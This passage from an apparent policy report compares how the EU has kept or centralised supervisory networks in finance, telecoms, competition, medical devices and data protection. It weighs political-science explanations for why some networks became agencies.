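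After the collapse, the Commission asked ESMA to examine how Germany had supervised Wirecard's financial reporting. ESMA used a peer review, a procedure that some EBA board members had recommended in the Danske case. In its report of November 2020, ESMA criticised both BaFin and the private panel that checked company accounts on Germany's behalf. BaFin had too little information about its employees' shareholdings to rule out conflicts of interest. It had also reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before it acted, that ESMA saw a heightened risk of political influence. ESMA also found weaknesses in how the two bodies had divided the work and in how the panel had examined Wirecard's accounts.

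Regulators could therefore criticise one of the largest national authorities in public when they did not have to declare that it had broken the law. However, the review came after the company had failed, and by then few people would defend how it had been supervised. The review compared Germany's conduct with ESMA's guidelines and could not require Germany to change anything. Germany later abolished the two-part system and gave BaFin stronger powers, but it was also under heavy pressure from a parliamentary inquiry and investors who had lost money.

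A crypto case again raised the problem of relying on the home authority. Under EU law, a crypto company licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them. In July 2025 another ESMA peer review found that Malta had licensed a company before resolving important questions about it. Two months later the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly, which shows that national regulators do not always oppose moving supervision to a central agency.

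### The markets proposal of December 2025

On 4 December 2025 the Commission proposed a package of laws on market integration and supervision. ESMA would directly supervise important trading venues, clearing houses and central securities depositories, which hold and transfer shares and bonds. It would also supervise every crypto-asset service provider, according to Eunews. A new executive board with five independent members would make decisions about individual firms, according to a note from the Council of the European Union. National regulators would keep their seats on the Board of Supervisors but would no longer make these decisions.

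Governments disagreed about which firms to transfer and how much control to give up. Agence Europe's *EU27 say they are ready to reach a general approach* (2026) reported that the finance ministers repeated their demands in July 2026. In October, Austria's finance ministry explained its position in APA-OTS's *Marterbauer* (2026), and Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026) reported Luxembourg's position.

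| Government | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | ESMA should directly supervise firms in all parts of the market |
| Netherlands | ESMA should supervise large pan-European firms of every type, with a decisive and independent board |
| Germany | The Frankfurt exchange must stay under national supervision |
| Belgium | Objective criteria with no exceptions for particular firms, and a strong role for national authorities |
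| Denmark, Portugal, Malta, Cyprus, Slovenia | ESMA should supervise only genuinely cross-border firms and rely on national supervisors for daily work |
| Austria | Accepted the October compromise, although it did not meet all of Austria's concerns |
| Luxembourg | Supported the October compromise |

Some of these positions reflect how the exchanges are organised. Euronext runs exchanges in several countries, including France and the Netherlands, and deals with a regulator in each, so a single supervisor could simplify its work. Deutsche Börse's main exchange, in Frankfurt, already has German supervisors, so it would gain less. At the end of September, Euronews' *Germany shields parts of Deutsche Börse from EU oversight* (2026) reported that Germany had protected parts of the group from the transfer.

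The finance ministers agreed on the main points of a joint position on 9 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Savings and investments union* (2026). They kept the plan to transfer supervision of the most significant cross-border trading venues, clearing houses and depositories to ESMA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). But they limited the immediate transfer of crypto companies to the most significant cross-border ones. The criteria also left out the Frankfurt and Madrid exchanges and some clearing houses and depositories, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ecofin* reported.

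The ministers accepted an executive board for ESMA but weakened it. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a lobbying consultancy's newsletter, reports that the national regulators on the Board of Supervisors could pause most of the executive board's decisions, and estimates that ten to fifteen crypto companies would move to ESMA supervision. The pause would let national regulators delay action against a firm that one of them wanted to protect. They would still have a reason to do one another favours, although, unlike in the Danske case, they would not have to accuse a colleague.

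Maria Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, told the ministers that reducing ESMA's role to suit "narrow national considerations" would make supervision less effective and could leave the EU with a costly and inadequate system. Belgium planned to take its own objections to the EU's heads of government.

The EU's governments had committed to finishing the legislation by the end of 2026. On 7 December, little more than three weeks before that deadline, Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs adopted its own position. Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l’Esma* reported that the committee wanted to put all EU clearing houses and central securities depositories under ESMA, which goes further than the ministers' compromise. The committee also adopted a mandate to open negotiations with the Council, according to *Build a real European capital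 market for European companies*, a statement by the EPP Group, Parliament's centre-right group.

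## Networks that were kept: telecoms, competition, medical devices and data protection

EU finance ministers accepted that ESMA should supervise some firms directly, but in telecoms, governments have refused to create a central regulator each time the Commission has proposed one. Networks also survived in medical devices, where national authorities resisted a transfer to the medicines agency, and in competition policy, where the Commission itself wanted to hand over work. In data protection, governments kept the network but chose a different arrangement when they later regulated large online platforms.

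### Telecoms: a European authority rejected

Before a national regulator can make a telephone company open its network to rivals, it has to define the market, establish that the company has significant power in it, and choose a remedy, such as a regulated access price. The veto the Commission gained in 2002 covers the first two decisions but not the remedy. Regulators could therefore agree that two markets had the same problem and still treat them differently.

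In November 2007 the Commission proposed a European Electronic Communications Market Authority. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2007)699* (European Commission, 2007), the heads of the national regulators would sit on its board. It would replace the European Regulators Group, take over the work of the EU's network security agency, and advise the Commission on national regulators' draft decisions. A companion proposal gave the Commission a veto over remedies as well. National regulators therefore stood to lose their most important remaining power to the Commission rather than to the new authority, which would mainly give advice.

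In June 2008 almost all member states opposed the authority, according to the European Parliament's *Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC) and the Office* (2008). Most ministers agreed that regulation should be more consistent, but they wanted to settle what a new body would do before deciding on its legal form. National regulators opposed the plan too. Two parliamentary committees rejected it in July, according to Agence Europe's *Rejection of European telecommunications authority confirmed* (2008).

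The governments' alternative was a Group of European Regulators in Telecoms that would remain a private body, with only limited powers for the Commission to contest national decisions (FleishmanHillard, *Council scuppers transfer of telecoms power to Brussels*, 2008). The 2009 compromise created the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), which brings the national regulators together and issues opinions and guidelines. A small EU agency, the BEREC Office, supports it but does not regulate. The Commission gained the right to delay and criticise a remedy, but not a general veto.

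In a case study of the sector, Boeger and Corkin suggest that the regulators' own networks helped determine what replaced them. This is plausible because the regulators already had a working organisation to offer governments as an alternative. In 2016 the Commission tried again to turn BEREC into a full agency, but governments and Parliament again kept the two-part structure.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of BEREC and the BEREC Office* (2026) found that BEREC had generally been effective. The telecoms law of 2018 required BEREC to produce 11 sets of guidelines, which national regulators mostly valued. But the guidelines are not binding and always leave room for national choices, so the Commission concluded they were not enough to create a single telecoms market. BEREC also often relied on the larger national regulators to lead its working groups.

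### What the Digital Networks Act would change

In January 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, a regulation to replace the 2018 directive. National regulators would still supervise telecoms companies, and the act would not revive the authority proposed in 2007. But it would strengthen the support office and rename it the Office for Digital Networks. The table lists some of the changes that BEREC (2026) criticised in a position paper that June.

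| | Current arrangement | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the office | Mainly administrative support | Also prepares an EU plan for network emergencies and a report on the single market |
| Working groups | Experts from national regulators chair them | Office staff could chair them too |
| Decisions by the regulators' board | Two-thirds majority | Simple majority of all members |

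The Commission would also gain a veto over the office's staffing and finances. BEREC fears that these changes together would gradually turn it into a centralised agency. The Commission hopes that a simple majority would produce decisions that give more weight to the single market, presumably because a minority of reluctant regulators could no longer block them. BEREC argues that the two-thirds rule has never prevented it from adopting ambitious opinions.

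Another part of the proposal could make supervision less centralised in practice. Under a "single passport", a company would notify one member state and could then operate in all of them. In March BEREC (2026) warned that much of the enforcement would fall to the country of first notification, which could delay enforcement and encourage companies to choose a convenient regulator. BEREC is made up of national regulators, which have an interest in defending the current system, but the dispute over Malta's crypto licences gives its warning some support.

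The EU's advisory group on radio spectrum also opposed the new office, according to Telecompaper's *EU radio spectrum advisor questions proposed licensing reforms*. Parliament was still working on its position in October 2026. In *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, published on a technology industry association's website, Stecher (2026) complained that the lead negotiator's draft extended old telecoms obligations to new kinds of company.

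### Competition: an overloaded centre shares its work

Under a regulation of 1962, firms could notify the Commission of agreements to cooperate, such as exclusive distribution contracts. Only the Commission could exempt these agreements from the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition. By 1967 it had a backlog of more than 37,000 cases. It dealt with many of them through general exemptions for common types of contract, and closed most of the others with informal letters.

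Notification also drew officials' attention to the wrong cases. Members of secret price-fixing cartels did not notify them, so most files concerned agreements that did little harm. In 35 years the Commission prohibited only nine notified agreements that had drawn no complaint. More staff could have cleared the backlog sooner, but they would still have spent their time on harmless agreements.

Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in May 2004, abolished notification. Firms now judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, and the authorities look for breaches. The regulation also requires national competition authorities to apply EU law to any restrictive agreement or abuse of market power that may affect trade between member states. They work with the Commission in the European Competition Network (ECN), which allocates cases as follows:

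1. An authority that opens an investigation informs the Commission before or just after its first formal step, and usually shares the information with the other members.
2. The members settle who will handle the case, normally within two months. A national authority is well placed if the conduct substantially affects its market and it can gather the evidence and end the breach. The Commission is particularly well placed if the conduct affects more than three member states.
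3. At least 30 days before a national authority orders a firm to end a breach, it sends the Commission its draft decision.
4. The Commission can take over the case by opening its own proceedings, after consulting any national authority that is already working on it. The national authorities then lose the power to decide it.

The Commission has promised to use the last power sparingly once a case has been allocated. It may step in if, for example, national authorities risk reaching conflicting decisions or one of them unduly drags out its investigation. A national authority therefore cannot reliably protect a domestic firm by opening a case and leaving it unfinished.

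Sometimes the authorities split a case. In 2020 the Commission began investigating how Amazon chose which sellers to feature. The investigation covered every country in the European Economic Area except Italy, where the national authority already had a similar case. The Italian authority fined Amazon €1.1 billion in 2021. A year later the Commission accepted promises from the company and imposed no fine. Splitting the case avoided duplicate work, but it did not ensure that similar conduct led to similar results.

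By 2017 the network's members had taken more than 1,000 enforcement decisions under the new system, about 85 per cent of them at national level. Most researchers consider the network a success, as do the Commission and national authorities, though the Commission and the authorities are judging their own work. The number of decisions also does not measure their quality. Because the reform both shared out the work and ended notification, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

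Some national authorities in the network lacked staff, independence from ministers or the power to impose effective fines. A directive adopted in 2018 set minimum standards for all three, which improved the authorities without replacing them.

An independent European competition agency would have added little to the network. The Commission already had its own investigators, could fine firms directly and could take over cases. It had also rejected the idea of such an agency in the 1990s. National authorities gained powers in 2004 and had little reason to ask for a different system.

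### Medical devices: a scandal without an agency

The maker of a higher-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, rather than the public authority's approval that a drug company needs. A notified body is usually a private company that a national authority has designated to certify devices. National authorities also supervise the notified bodies and deal with dangerous devices already on sale.

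Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced their visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone.

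In 2012 the Commission proposed stricter rules but kept the national authorities in charge. Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted central approval of devices to protect patients, according to the trade magazine Medical Device Developments. Clinica's *Time to think again over EU scrutiny measure* set out the opposing argument that even approval by a public authority would not have prevented the fraud. The objection is a good one, because an agency in 2010 would probably have assessed the silicone PIP declared rather than the silicone it used. Surprise inspections addressed this problem more directly, and the new law made them compulsory.

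The Commission had considered a central agency before the scandal. In 2008 its health department wanted the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to coordinate reports of dangerous devices and to demand corrections from notified bodies. Parliament and the EMA supported the idea. National authorities strongly opposed it, and van Kreij gives two reasons why they succeeded.

National authorities employed most of the people who knew how to supervise devices, so an expanded EMA would have had to borrow their staff. They also argued that medicines regulators' methods were unsuitable for devices. Device authorities investigated every reported incident, while medicines authorities collected reports and looked for statistical patterns. The British authority warned that waiting for enough reports to reveal a pattern would endanger patients. Device manufacturers also feared that the EMA would treat their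 products like drugs.

The authorities may have made these arguments partly to protect their own position, as van Kreij acknowledges, but he concludes that differences in professional method mattered most. His interviews covered both devices and accident investigation, and included nine people from national authorities but no members of Parliament. They may therefore explain the regulators' reasoning better than that of the politicians who wanted a central agency.

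Several national authorities and the industry were fairly open to a central body that would oversee notified bodies, so national opposition does not explain why the EU decided against a separate agency for medical devices. Senior Commission officials rejected this option because a new agency would be expensive and politically awkward. Strengthening the network was cheaper and quicker, since the staff and working groups already existed.

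The 2017 regulation set up the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national representatives agree on guidance. Joint teams of Commission and national experts now assess the private notified bodies, which still issue the certificates. National authorities must coordinate their response when a serious incident concerns several countries.

The EMA has had a limited role since 2022, when it took over running expert panels that advise on certain high-risk devices. The national authorities' attitude also changed. In July 2025 groups representing device and medicines authorities called for more central regulation, after finding that the 2017 rules still left coordination fragmented, according to CMS's *European Medical Device Regulatory Framework*, a law firm's note. An earlier resolution from Parliament had not asked for central governance, which dismayed many in the industry. Sabina Hoekstra-van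 den Bosch, writing in Citeline's *Centralized Medtech Regulation*, supported central decisions on how to classify products and on devices for rare conditions, but did not expect them to solve all the sector's problems.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the regulation. The EMA would give national authorities more scientific, technical and administrative support in coordinating their work, and the expert panels would have a larger role. The proposal would not make the EMA responsible for approving devices.

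### Data protection: one country's caseload

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives a company operating across the EU a single lead authority in the country of its main establishment. A Spanish user can complain about Facebook to the Spanish regulator, but the Irish Data Protection Commission leads the case because Meta, Facebook's owner, has its European headquarters in Dublin. Google, Apple, TikTok and LinkedIn also have their main EU establishments in Ireland. The lead-authority system does not cover companies without an EU establishment, so Italy could act alone against ChatGPT in 2023.

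Ireland has just over 1 per cent of the EU's population. If a privacy breach harms users equally in every country, almost 99 per cent of the benefit of stopping it goes to people elsewhere, while the jobs and tax revenue from the technology companies stay in Ireland. A bank supervisor is in a similar position when most of the bank's depositors are abroad. This incentive gives other countries a reason to want some control over the Irish regulator's decisions, but it does not prove that the regulator is lenient, because the law makes it independent of the government.

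The GDPR gives them that control through a dispute procedure. After an investigation, the lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept their objections, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities. The board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in complex cases. If it does not decide in time, it has two more weeks to do so by a simple majority. The lead authority must then apply the board's ruling in its final decision.

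The board has used this power to demand much higher fines than the Irish regulator had planned.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

National data regulators were willing to overrule a fellow regulator, unlike the banking supervisors in the Danske case. But the data regulators were judging a company's conduct rather than the other regulator's, and they had to answer to residents of their own countries who had complained.

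The procedure works much less well against delay, since the board normally cannot vote until the lead authority produces a draft. The complaint behind the Facebook fine was filed on the day the GDPR took effect, more than four and a half years before the final decision. In an emergency, another authority can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the board to act, but it must justify the urgency each time. Norway did this in 2023 to restrict Meta's use of personal data for advertising, and the board then required Ireland to extend the ban across the European Economic Area.

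### Two accounts of the Irish regulator

Critics and the Irish regulator use very different figures. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, whose organisation noyb has brought many of the main cases. By his count, the regulator dismisses 99.93 per cent of complaints without a substantive decision, and it has never completed an inquiry into Google. Zenner and Koomen, who want an independent EU enforcer, also report claims that the regulator has too few resources, and they criticise Ireland's appointment of a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner.

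The regulator's own statistics show 969 valid cross-border complaints for which it was the lead authority between May 2018 and the end of 2021. It had concluded 65 per cent of them, including 82 per cent of those from 2018. It also points to its fines, which came to €652 million in 2024 and about €4 billion in total by mid-2025.

The two percentages are compatible because they measure different things. Schrems counts complaints that led to a substantive decision, while the regulator also counts those it closed in other ways, such as by a settlement between the company and the person who complained. A settlement may satisfy that person, but it does not establish whether the company broke the law or make it change how it treats other users. The figures also cover different sets of complaints, because the regulator's 65 per cent excludes purely Irish cases.

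Fines are no easier to compare. In 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, according to Zenner and Koomen, while about a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. The Irish regulator's total for that year came from three fines against Meta and LinkedIn, so it ranks among the toughest authorities by value but among the least active by number. The value of Irish fines also includes money the regulator had not intended to demand, including the whole €1.2 billion in the data transfer case. Delay is a stronger criticism than general leniency, because even a very large fine comes too late for users whose data a company has misused for years.

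In 2025 the EU adopted a procedural regulation for cross-border GDPR cases, which applies from April 2027. It sets common conditions for accepting complaints and requires the lead authority to share its view of the main issues earlier, so that other authorities can object before it finishes its work. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to submit a draft decision, with up to 12 months more for complex cases. Straightforward cases will follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit.

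These deadlines address the board's main weakness, but the same authority still runs the investigation. If the Irish regulator lacks the staff to finish an inquiry into a large company within 27 months, a legal deadline will not give it more staff. Unlike in competition policy, the Commission cannot take over a delayed GDPR case.

### Why the largest platforms went to the Commission

The EU was drafting the Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, while complaints about Irish enforcement were growing. In December 2020 the Commission proposed that the home authority should supervise even the largest platforms at first, and that the Commission could step in if that authority failed to deal with a breach. This would have been stronger than the GDPR system, but a slow home authority could still have held up a case.

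Governments wanted to avoid repeating that experience, but they disagreed about how. France wanted the countries where users lived to have more power over platforms based elsewhere. Ireland and several others defended supervision by a platform's home country, partly because a platform might otherwise have to follow conflicting orders from 27 authorities. Having the Commission supervise the largest platforms offered both sides something, because France would no longer depend on the Irish regulator and the platforms would not have to answer to every national authority.

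In November 2021 the governments agreed to give the Commission direct supervision of the largest platforms, and the final 2022 law kept this arrangement. Direct supervision applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission alone enforces their special duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks their services create for society. For the law's other duties, the home authority can act against one of these platforms only if the Commission has not opened a case on the same breach. The Commission can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervision.

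Zenner and Koomen also attribute the Commission's central role to the failures of decentralised enforcement. The GDPR's enforcement problems were probably not the only reason, because few national authorities had experience with the new duties and the Commission already handled competition cases against the same companies. But those problems best explain why governments went further than the Commission first proposed.

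The new law left GDPR cases with national regulators. The Commission can now investigate whether TikTok's design endangers children, but the Irish regulator still leads investigations into how TikTok handles their personal data.

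## What triggered the upgrades: rival explanations compared

Telecoms regulators could ignore their network's guidelines, just as medicines regulators could ignore their committee's opinions. Yet governments agreed to binding European licences for some medicines and repeatedly refused a central telecoms regulator. Political scientists have offered five main explanations for such differences, which overlap but predict upgrades in different cases.

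### Need and ambition

The simplest explanation is that governments centralise when coordination fails badly enough. Coen and Thatcher found that officials mainly gave this reason for creating the networks, and the same reasoning extends to agencies. *How to tame the beast* (Maggetti and Vagionaki, 2022) calls this the functional view and cites Mathieu, who links the degree of centralisation in a sector to what is at stake in solving its problems. If this view is right, upgrades should come where networks perform worst.

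However, the same need can be met in several ways. *The Politics of 'Eurocratic' Structure and the New European Agencies* (Kelemen 2002) points out that the EU could have met the demands of the single market by giving the Commission more staff and authority. Companies and governments also disagree about what is needed. A new telephone company needs equal treatment in every country, but a government that owns the old monopoly may prefer that every regulator except its own enforce the rules. *Building the Eurocracy* (Tarrant and Kelemen 2007) therefore calls the functional account one-sided.

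Kelemen argues that the Commission proposed agencies because it wanted to extend EU regulation in the late 1980s, but the Council and Parliament strictly limited its staff budget. Agencies would let the EU take on more technical work without a larger Commission. Governments insisted that their own appointees control them, and the EU then set up six regulatory agencies between 1990 and 1994. On this account, upgrades should follow when the Commission cannot grow and governments will accept an agency as a substitute.

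This explanation accounts better for where proposals come from than for which ones succeed. In telecoms the Commission tried regulation by its own competition department, then a European regulator, then a veto over national decisions, and then a stronger network. In late 2006 it privately offered to hand its power to review national market analyses to the network, if the regulators would also review one another's remedies and take binding majority decisions. The regulators wanted the power but refused the condition. The Commission has not always favoured agencies either. It rejected a central licensing body for medicines in 1980 and later decided against a separate agency for medical devices.

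### Governments with something to lose

Tarrant and Kelemen argue that distributional conflict, meaning disputes over whose firms and workers will gain from regulation, decides how much power governments give a central body. When the stakes are high, governments leave decisions to national regulators they can influence and add a weak network above them. Governments accept a strong central body only when less is at stake.

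To test this, Tarrant and Kelemen compared state ownership across sectors in the mid-2000s. Governments held stakes of more than a quarter in 26 national postal companies and 24 railways, compared with 12 telephone companies, nine electricity companies and four gas companies. Postal and rail regulators hardly discussed rivals' access to these companies' infrastructure. Telecoms regulators discussed access but wrote only vague guidelines, while energy regulators asked for the power to make binding decisions. In medicines, where states owned less than 8 per cent of the industry by value, the EU already had an agency.

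Governments with opposite aims could both prefer a network to a central agency. In the 1990s Britain was cutting the prices that its dominant telephone company charged rivals. The former head of its regulator told Tarrant and Kelemen that Britain feared France and Germany would use a European body to slow it down. Portugal also opposed a strong European body, but it was then asking for permission to delay competition.

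Tarrant and Kelemen also found signs that some governments wanted enforcement to remain weak. A company that owns a telephone network and competes with firms using it can charge them more than it charges itself, so regulators may require separate accounts that reveal the difference. In 1997 a negotiator from a large member state told British officials that his government would accept this principle but not binding guidelines, so that nobody would know whether discrimination was taking place. In 2006, 13 of the 17 countries assessed by ECTA, an association of new telecoms companies, scored half marks or less for their rules on separate accounts. ECTA's members wanted stricter rules, so its scores are not neutral.

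State ownership is a crude measure, as Tarrant and Kelemen acknowledge, because a government can sell a company and still protect it. Banking is a harder problem for their explanation. Governments had even more to lose there than in telecoms, but in 2012 the euro area countries agreed to give supervision to the ECB. Tarrant and Kelemen allow for exceptions where governments badly need to make a credible commitment, as when they made the ECB independent in the 1990s. But unless someone can predict when that need will outweigh what governments stand to lose, the theory is compatible with either result.

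### Regulators who shape their own reform

Layering, as Thatcher and Coen describe it, implies that change will come in small steps, that old bodies will survive inside new ones or alongside them, and that plans governments reject will come back later. The last two have happened often. Of the informal networks they studied in securities, telecoms and energy, only the securities network disappeared, by becoming CESR.

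Boeger and Corkin, in *Institutional Path-dependencies in Europe's Networked Modes of Governance*, used 44 interviews to trace how telecoms regulators influenced the 2009 reform. The regulators disagreed at first but soon united around a two-page paper that rejected a central agency. They proposed a small secretariat without regulatory powers, and a pause during which the Commission could question a remedy but not veto it. The final law closely resembled their proposal. Britain's regulator worked against its own government, which had supported the veto.

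Late in the negotiations the Czech government, which was chairing the Council, proposed a larger agency. Some regulators told Boeger and Corkin that they had spent a weekend rewriting the text and then persuaded their ministries to submit it. Boeger and Corkin could not confirm this. Their interviews deliberately favoured regulators over other participants, and they say that a study of one sector cannot prove what caused the result. Germany and Spain fiercely opposed the veto, so the Commission might have lost even without the regulators' lobbying.

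Layering explains the form of a reform better than its timing. In 2004, CESR questioned the need for a central securities regulator, using much the same arguments as the telecoms regulators. Seven years later, ESMA replaced CESR. One of Maggetti and Vagionaki's interviewees recalled no real opposition from national authorities by then, which suggests a change that layering alone cannot explain.

### Crisis and control

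The financial crisis is the obvious explanation for the upgrades. Maggetti and Vagionaki examined its role by comparing CESR with the European Competition Network, which remained a network. The two started within about two years of each other with similar formal structures, and their members regulated large private firms. The comparison draws on official documents and nine interviews with people who had worked in or with the networks.

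According to Maggetti and Vagionaki, CESR had become too independent for the EU institutions. It had added expert groups, adopted majority voting and begun to act as a political player. The financial crisis gave legislators a chance to replace it with an agency that had more powers but answered to Parliament and the Council, and whose budget passed through the Commission. Four of the interviewees said that ESMA would not have been created in 2011 without the crisis. The competition network stayed under the Commission's influence, and nobody seriously proposed turning it into an agency. If this explanation is right, we should expect an upgrade when a crisis makes an older reform plan acceptable, especially if the EU institutions have lost control of the network.

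The evidence is convincing on timing but weaker on control. CESR had both faced a crisis and become independent, while the competition network had done neither, so comparing them cannot separate the two causes. The same reform replaced CEBS, the banking network, which had played little part in the crisis. De Larosière's group had complained that the committees had too little power. The heads of the national regulators also kept their votes on ESMA's board, which is strange if legislators mainly wanted to rein them in.

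A crisis also does not determine how much power moves to a central agency. After the outbreak of BSE ("mad cow disease"), the EU created a food safety agency, but Kelemen lists its functions as gathering information, analysing risks and giving advice.

### A checklist of failure signals

The explanations disagree about how much a network's performance matters, so it helps to compare the networks on the same points. A failure signal is an observable sign that a network is not producing common, timely or effective regulation. Five signals recur in the cases:

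- **Non-binding results:** members agree on a standard or an opinion, but a member can ignore it without legal consequences.
- **Unfinished work:** shared tasks run years late or members never complete them.
- **Home-authority leniency:** a regulator goes easy on a domestic firm although much of the harm falls on people or companies from other countries.
- **Refusal to discipline peers:** members will not rule against one another, or they drop reviews that would expose poor performers.
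- **Unequal capacity:** some members lack the staff, money or legal powers to do their share.

The table adds two outside pressures: industry demand for a more central system and a public failure with a clear date. For upgraded networks, the entries describe the period before the upgrade. "Partly" means the evidence is indirect, disputed or limited, and a dash means there is no clear evidence. Several entries are close judgements.

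| Case | Non-binding results | Unfinished work | Home-authority leniency | Refusal to discipline peers | Unequal capacity | Industry demand | Datable public failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Yes | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly | No | Agency, 1995 |
| Aviation | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | No | Agency, 2003 |
| Chemicals | Partly | Yes | – | – | Partly | No | No | Agency, 2007 |
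| Banking | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | 2008 and 2012 | Agency, 2011; ECB, 2014 |
| Securities | Yes | – | – | – | Partly | Partly | 2008 | Agency, 2011 |
| Money laundering | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | 2018 | Agency, 2025 |
| Telecoms | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Network kept |
| Competition | No | No | No | – | Yes | – | No | Network kept |
| Medical devices | Yes | – | – | – | – | Partly | 2010 | Network kept |
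| Data protection | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | – | No | Network kept |

### Which signals separate the two groups

Networks with more failure signals were not more likely to lose their work to a central body. Telecoms has the highest number of clear signals in the table. Tarrant and Kelemen report that six of 25 national telecoms regulators answered a questionnaire in 2005, and none of them felt obliged to follow the network's papers. The network had also planned to check which members applied the papers, but quietly dropped the exercise. Yet telecoms kept its network, while aviation, which had only one clear signal, got an agency. Researchers have studied telecoms unusually closely, which may exaggerate the contrast, but it still counts against the functional explanation.

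Non-binding results come closest to distinguishing the networks that were upgraded from those that were kept. All six upgraded networks had this problem at least partly, while competition and data protection, where authorities could already reach binding decisions, kept their networks. But telecoms and medical devices also had the problem and kept theirs, so it may be necessary for an upgrade but cannot be enough to cause one. Even this pattern depends on counting networks that had the problem only partly. Four of the six upgraded networks clearly had it, compared with two of the four that survived.

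Unfinished work, leniency by home authorities and refusal to discipline peers all occur both in networks that were upgraded and in those that were not. Unequal capacity is clearest in telecoms and competition, neither of which was upgraded. Governments can remedy unequal capacity with a less drastic step than an upgrade, by requiring each country to give its regulator enough staff and powers, as they did for competition authorities in 2018.

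Outside pressure is no more reliable as an explanation. Aviation companies clearly wanted a central system, but chemical companies benefited from delay and still got an agency. In telecoms, new entrants generally favoured European regulation and the former monopolies opposed it. Public failures preceded all three upgrades in finance but do not explain the three in product safety. Aviation got its agency without a disaster prompting it, and medical devices did not get one even after a scandal. Banking needed one crisis to get the EBA and a second to move supervision to the ECB.

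### How little ten cases can prove

Even the best pattern in the table could easily be a coincidence. Only two of the ten networks, competition and data protection, were free of non-binding results, and both are among the four that survived. If survival were unrelated to this feature, the chance of that happening would still be 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13 per cent. The table has seven columns, and if each had an independent 13 per cent chance of producing such a pattern, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.867⁷, or about 63 per cent.

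The ten cases in the table also provide fewer than ten separate tests of the explanations, because some are linked. The same reform replaced the banking and securities networks, and the money-laundering agency grew out of the banking agency's failures.

Choosing cases by their outcome causes a different problem. Someone who studied only the six upgraded networks would find non-binding results in all of them and might conclude that non-binding results lead to central agencies. But the telecoms and medical device networks also produced non-binding results and were not upgraded. The surviving networks in the table are a selected group too, because researchers tend to write about networks that somebody has tried to reform. A network that fails without anyone proposing an agency leaves much less evidence.

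The choice of surviving networks to compare also matters. Maggetti and Vagionaki discuss the principle that a case where an outcome did not occur is useful only if it could have occurred. The competition network meets this test only weakly, because the Commission already had central powers and had rejected a separate agency before the network existed. Telecoms and medical devices are better comparisons, because officials there proposed moving work to a central body and opponents defeated the proposals.

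### Fault, event and prior plan

A good explanation of an upgrade separates three things, though people often name only whatever happened just before it. The **underlying fault** is the lasting reason a network performs badly. The **event** forces or encourages governments to decide at a particular time, and it may have little to do with the fault. The **prior plan** is a proposal already developed when the event occurs.

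In banking, the fault was that home supervisors had an incentive to wait. The event in 2012 was Spain's need for rescue money, which had little to do with that fault because Bankia's business was mostly domestic. The prior plan was to give supervision to the ECB, an idea the de Larosière group had rejected in 2009.

The event that triggers an upgrade need not be a disaster. For medicines, it was the 1992 deadline for the single market, and the Commission had already considered a central licensing body in 1980. In aviation, industry had pressed for a single body for years before an attempt to create an international organisation by treaty ran into legal trouble, which opened the way for an EU agency. Money laundering is unusual because the event directly exposed the weakness in the existing system. In the Danske case, national supervisors voted against finding two fellow supervisors at fault,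 only weeks after governments had weakened a plan for more independent boards. The chemicals reform fits this pattern less well, because no single event clearly explains its timing.

Telecoms regulation had a fault and several prior plans for reform, but no comparable event. Governments could reject a European regulator without immediate consequences, and they did. Medical devices had both a scandal, the PIP fraud, and a 2008 plan to give the medicines agency a larger role. But that plan would not have prevented the fraud, which surprise inspections addressed more directly.

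The five explanations are therefore partly compatible, because they address different parts of an upgrade. Functional need concerns the fault in the network, while crisis concerns the event that prompts governments to act. The Commission's ambitions help explain who writes the plan, existing regulators influence its details, and distributional conflict affects whether governments accept it. The plan may still fail to correct the fault. After the 2008 crisis, governments replaced the banking network with the EBA, but home supervisors still had much the same reason to delay acting.

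## Which powers can legally be moved, and to whom

The EU's treaties set out the powers of institutions such as the Commission, the Council and the ECB, but they contain little about what an agency may do. Scholten and van Rijsbergen point out in *Limits of Agencification in the European Union* that the treaty articles on detailed rules do not list agencies among the bodies that can adopt such rules. The Court of Justice has therefore set many of the limits on agencies' powers, starting with a dispute about scrap metal.

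### Scrap metal and the Meroni test

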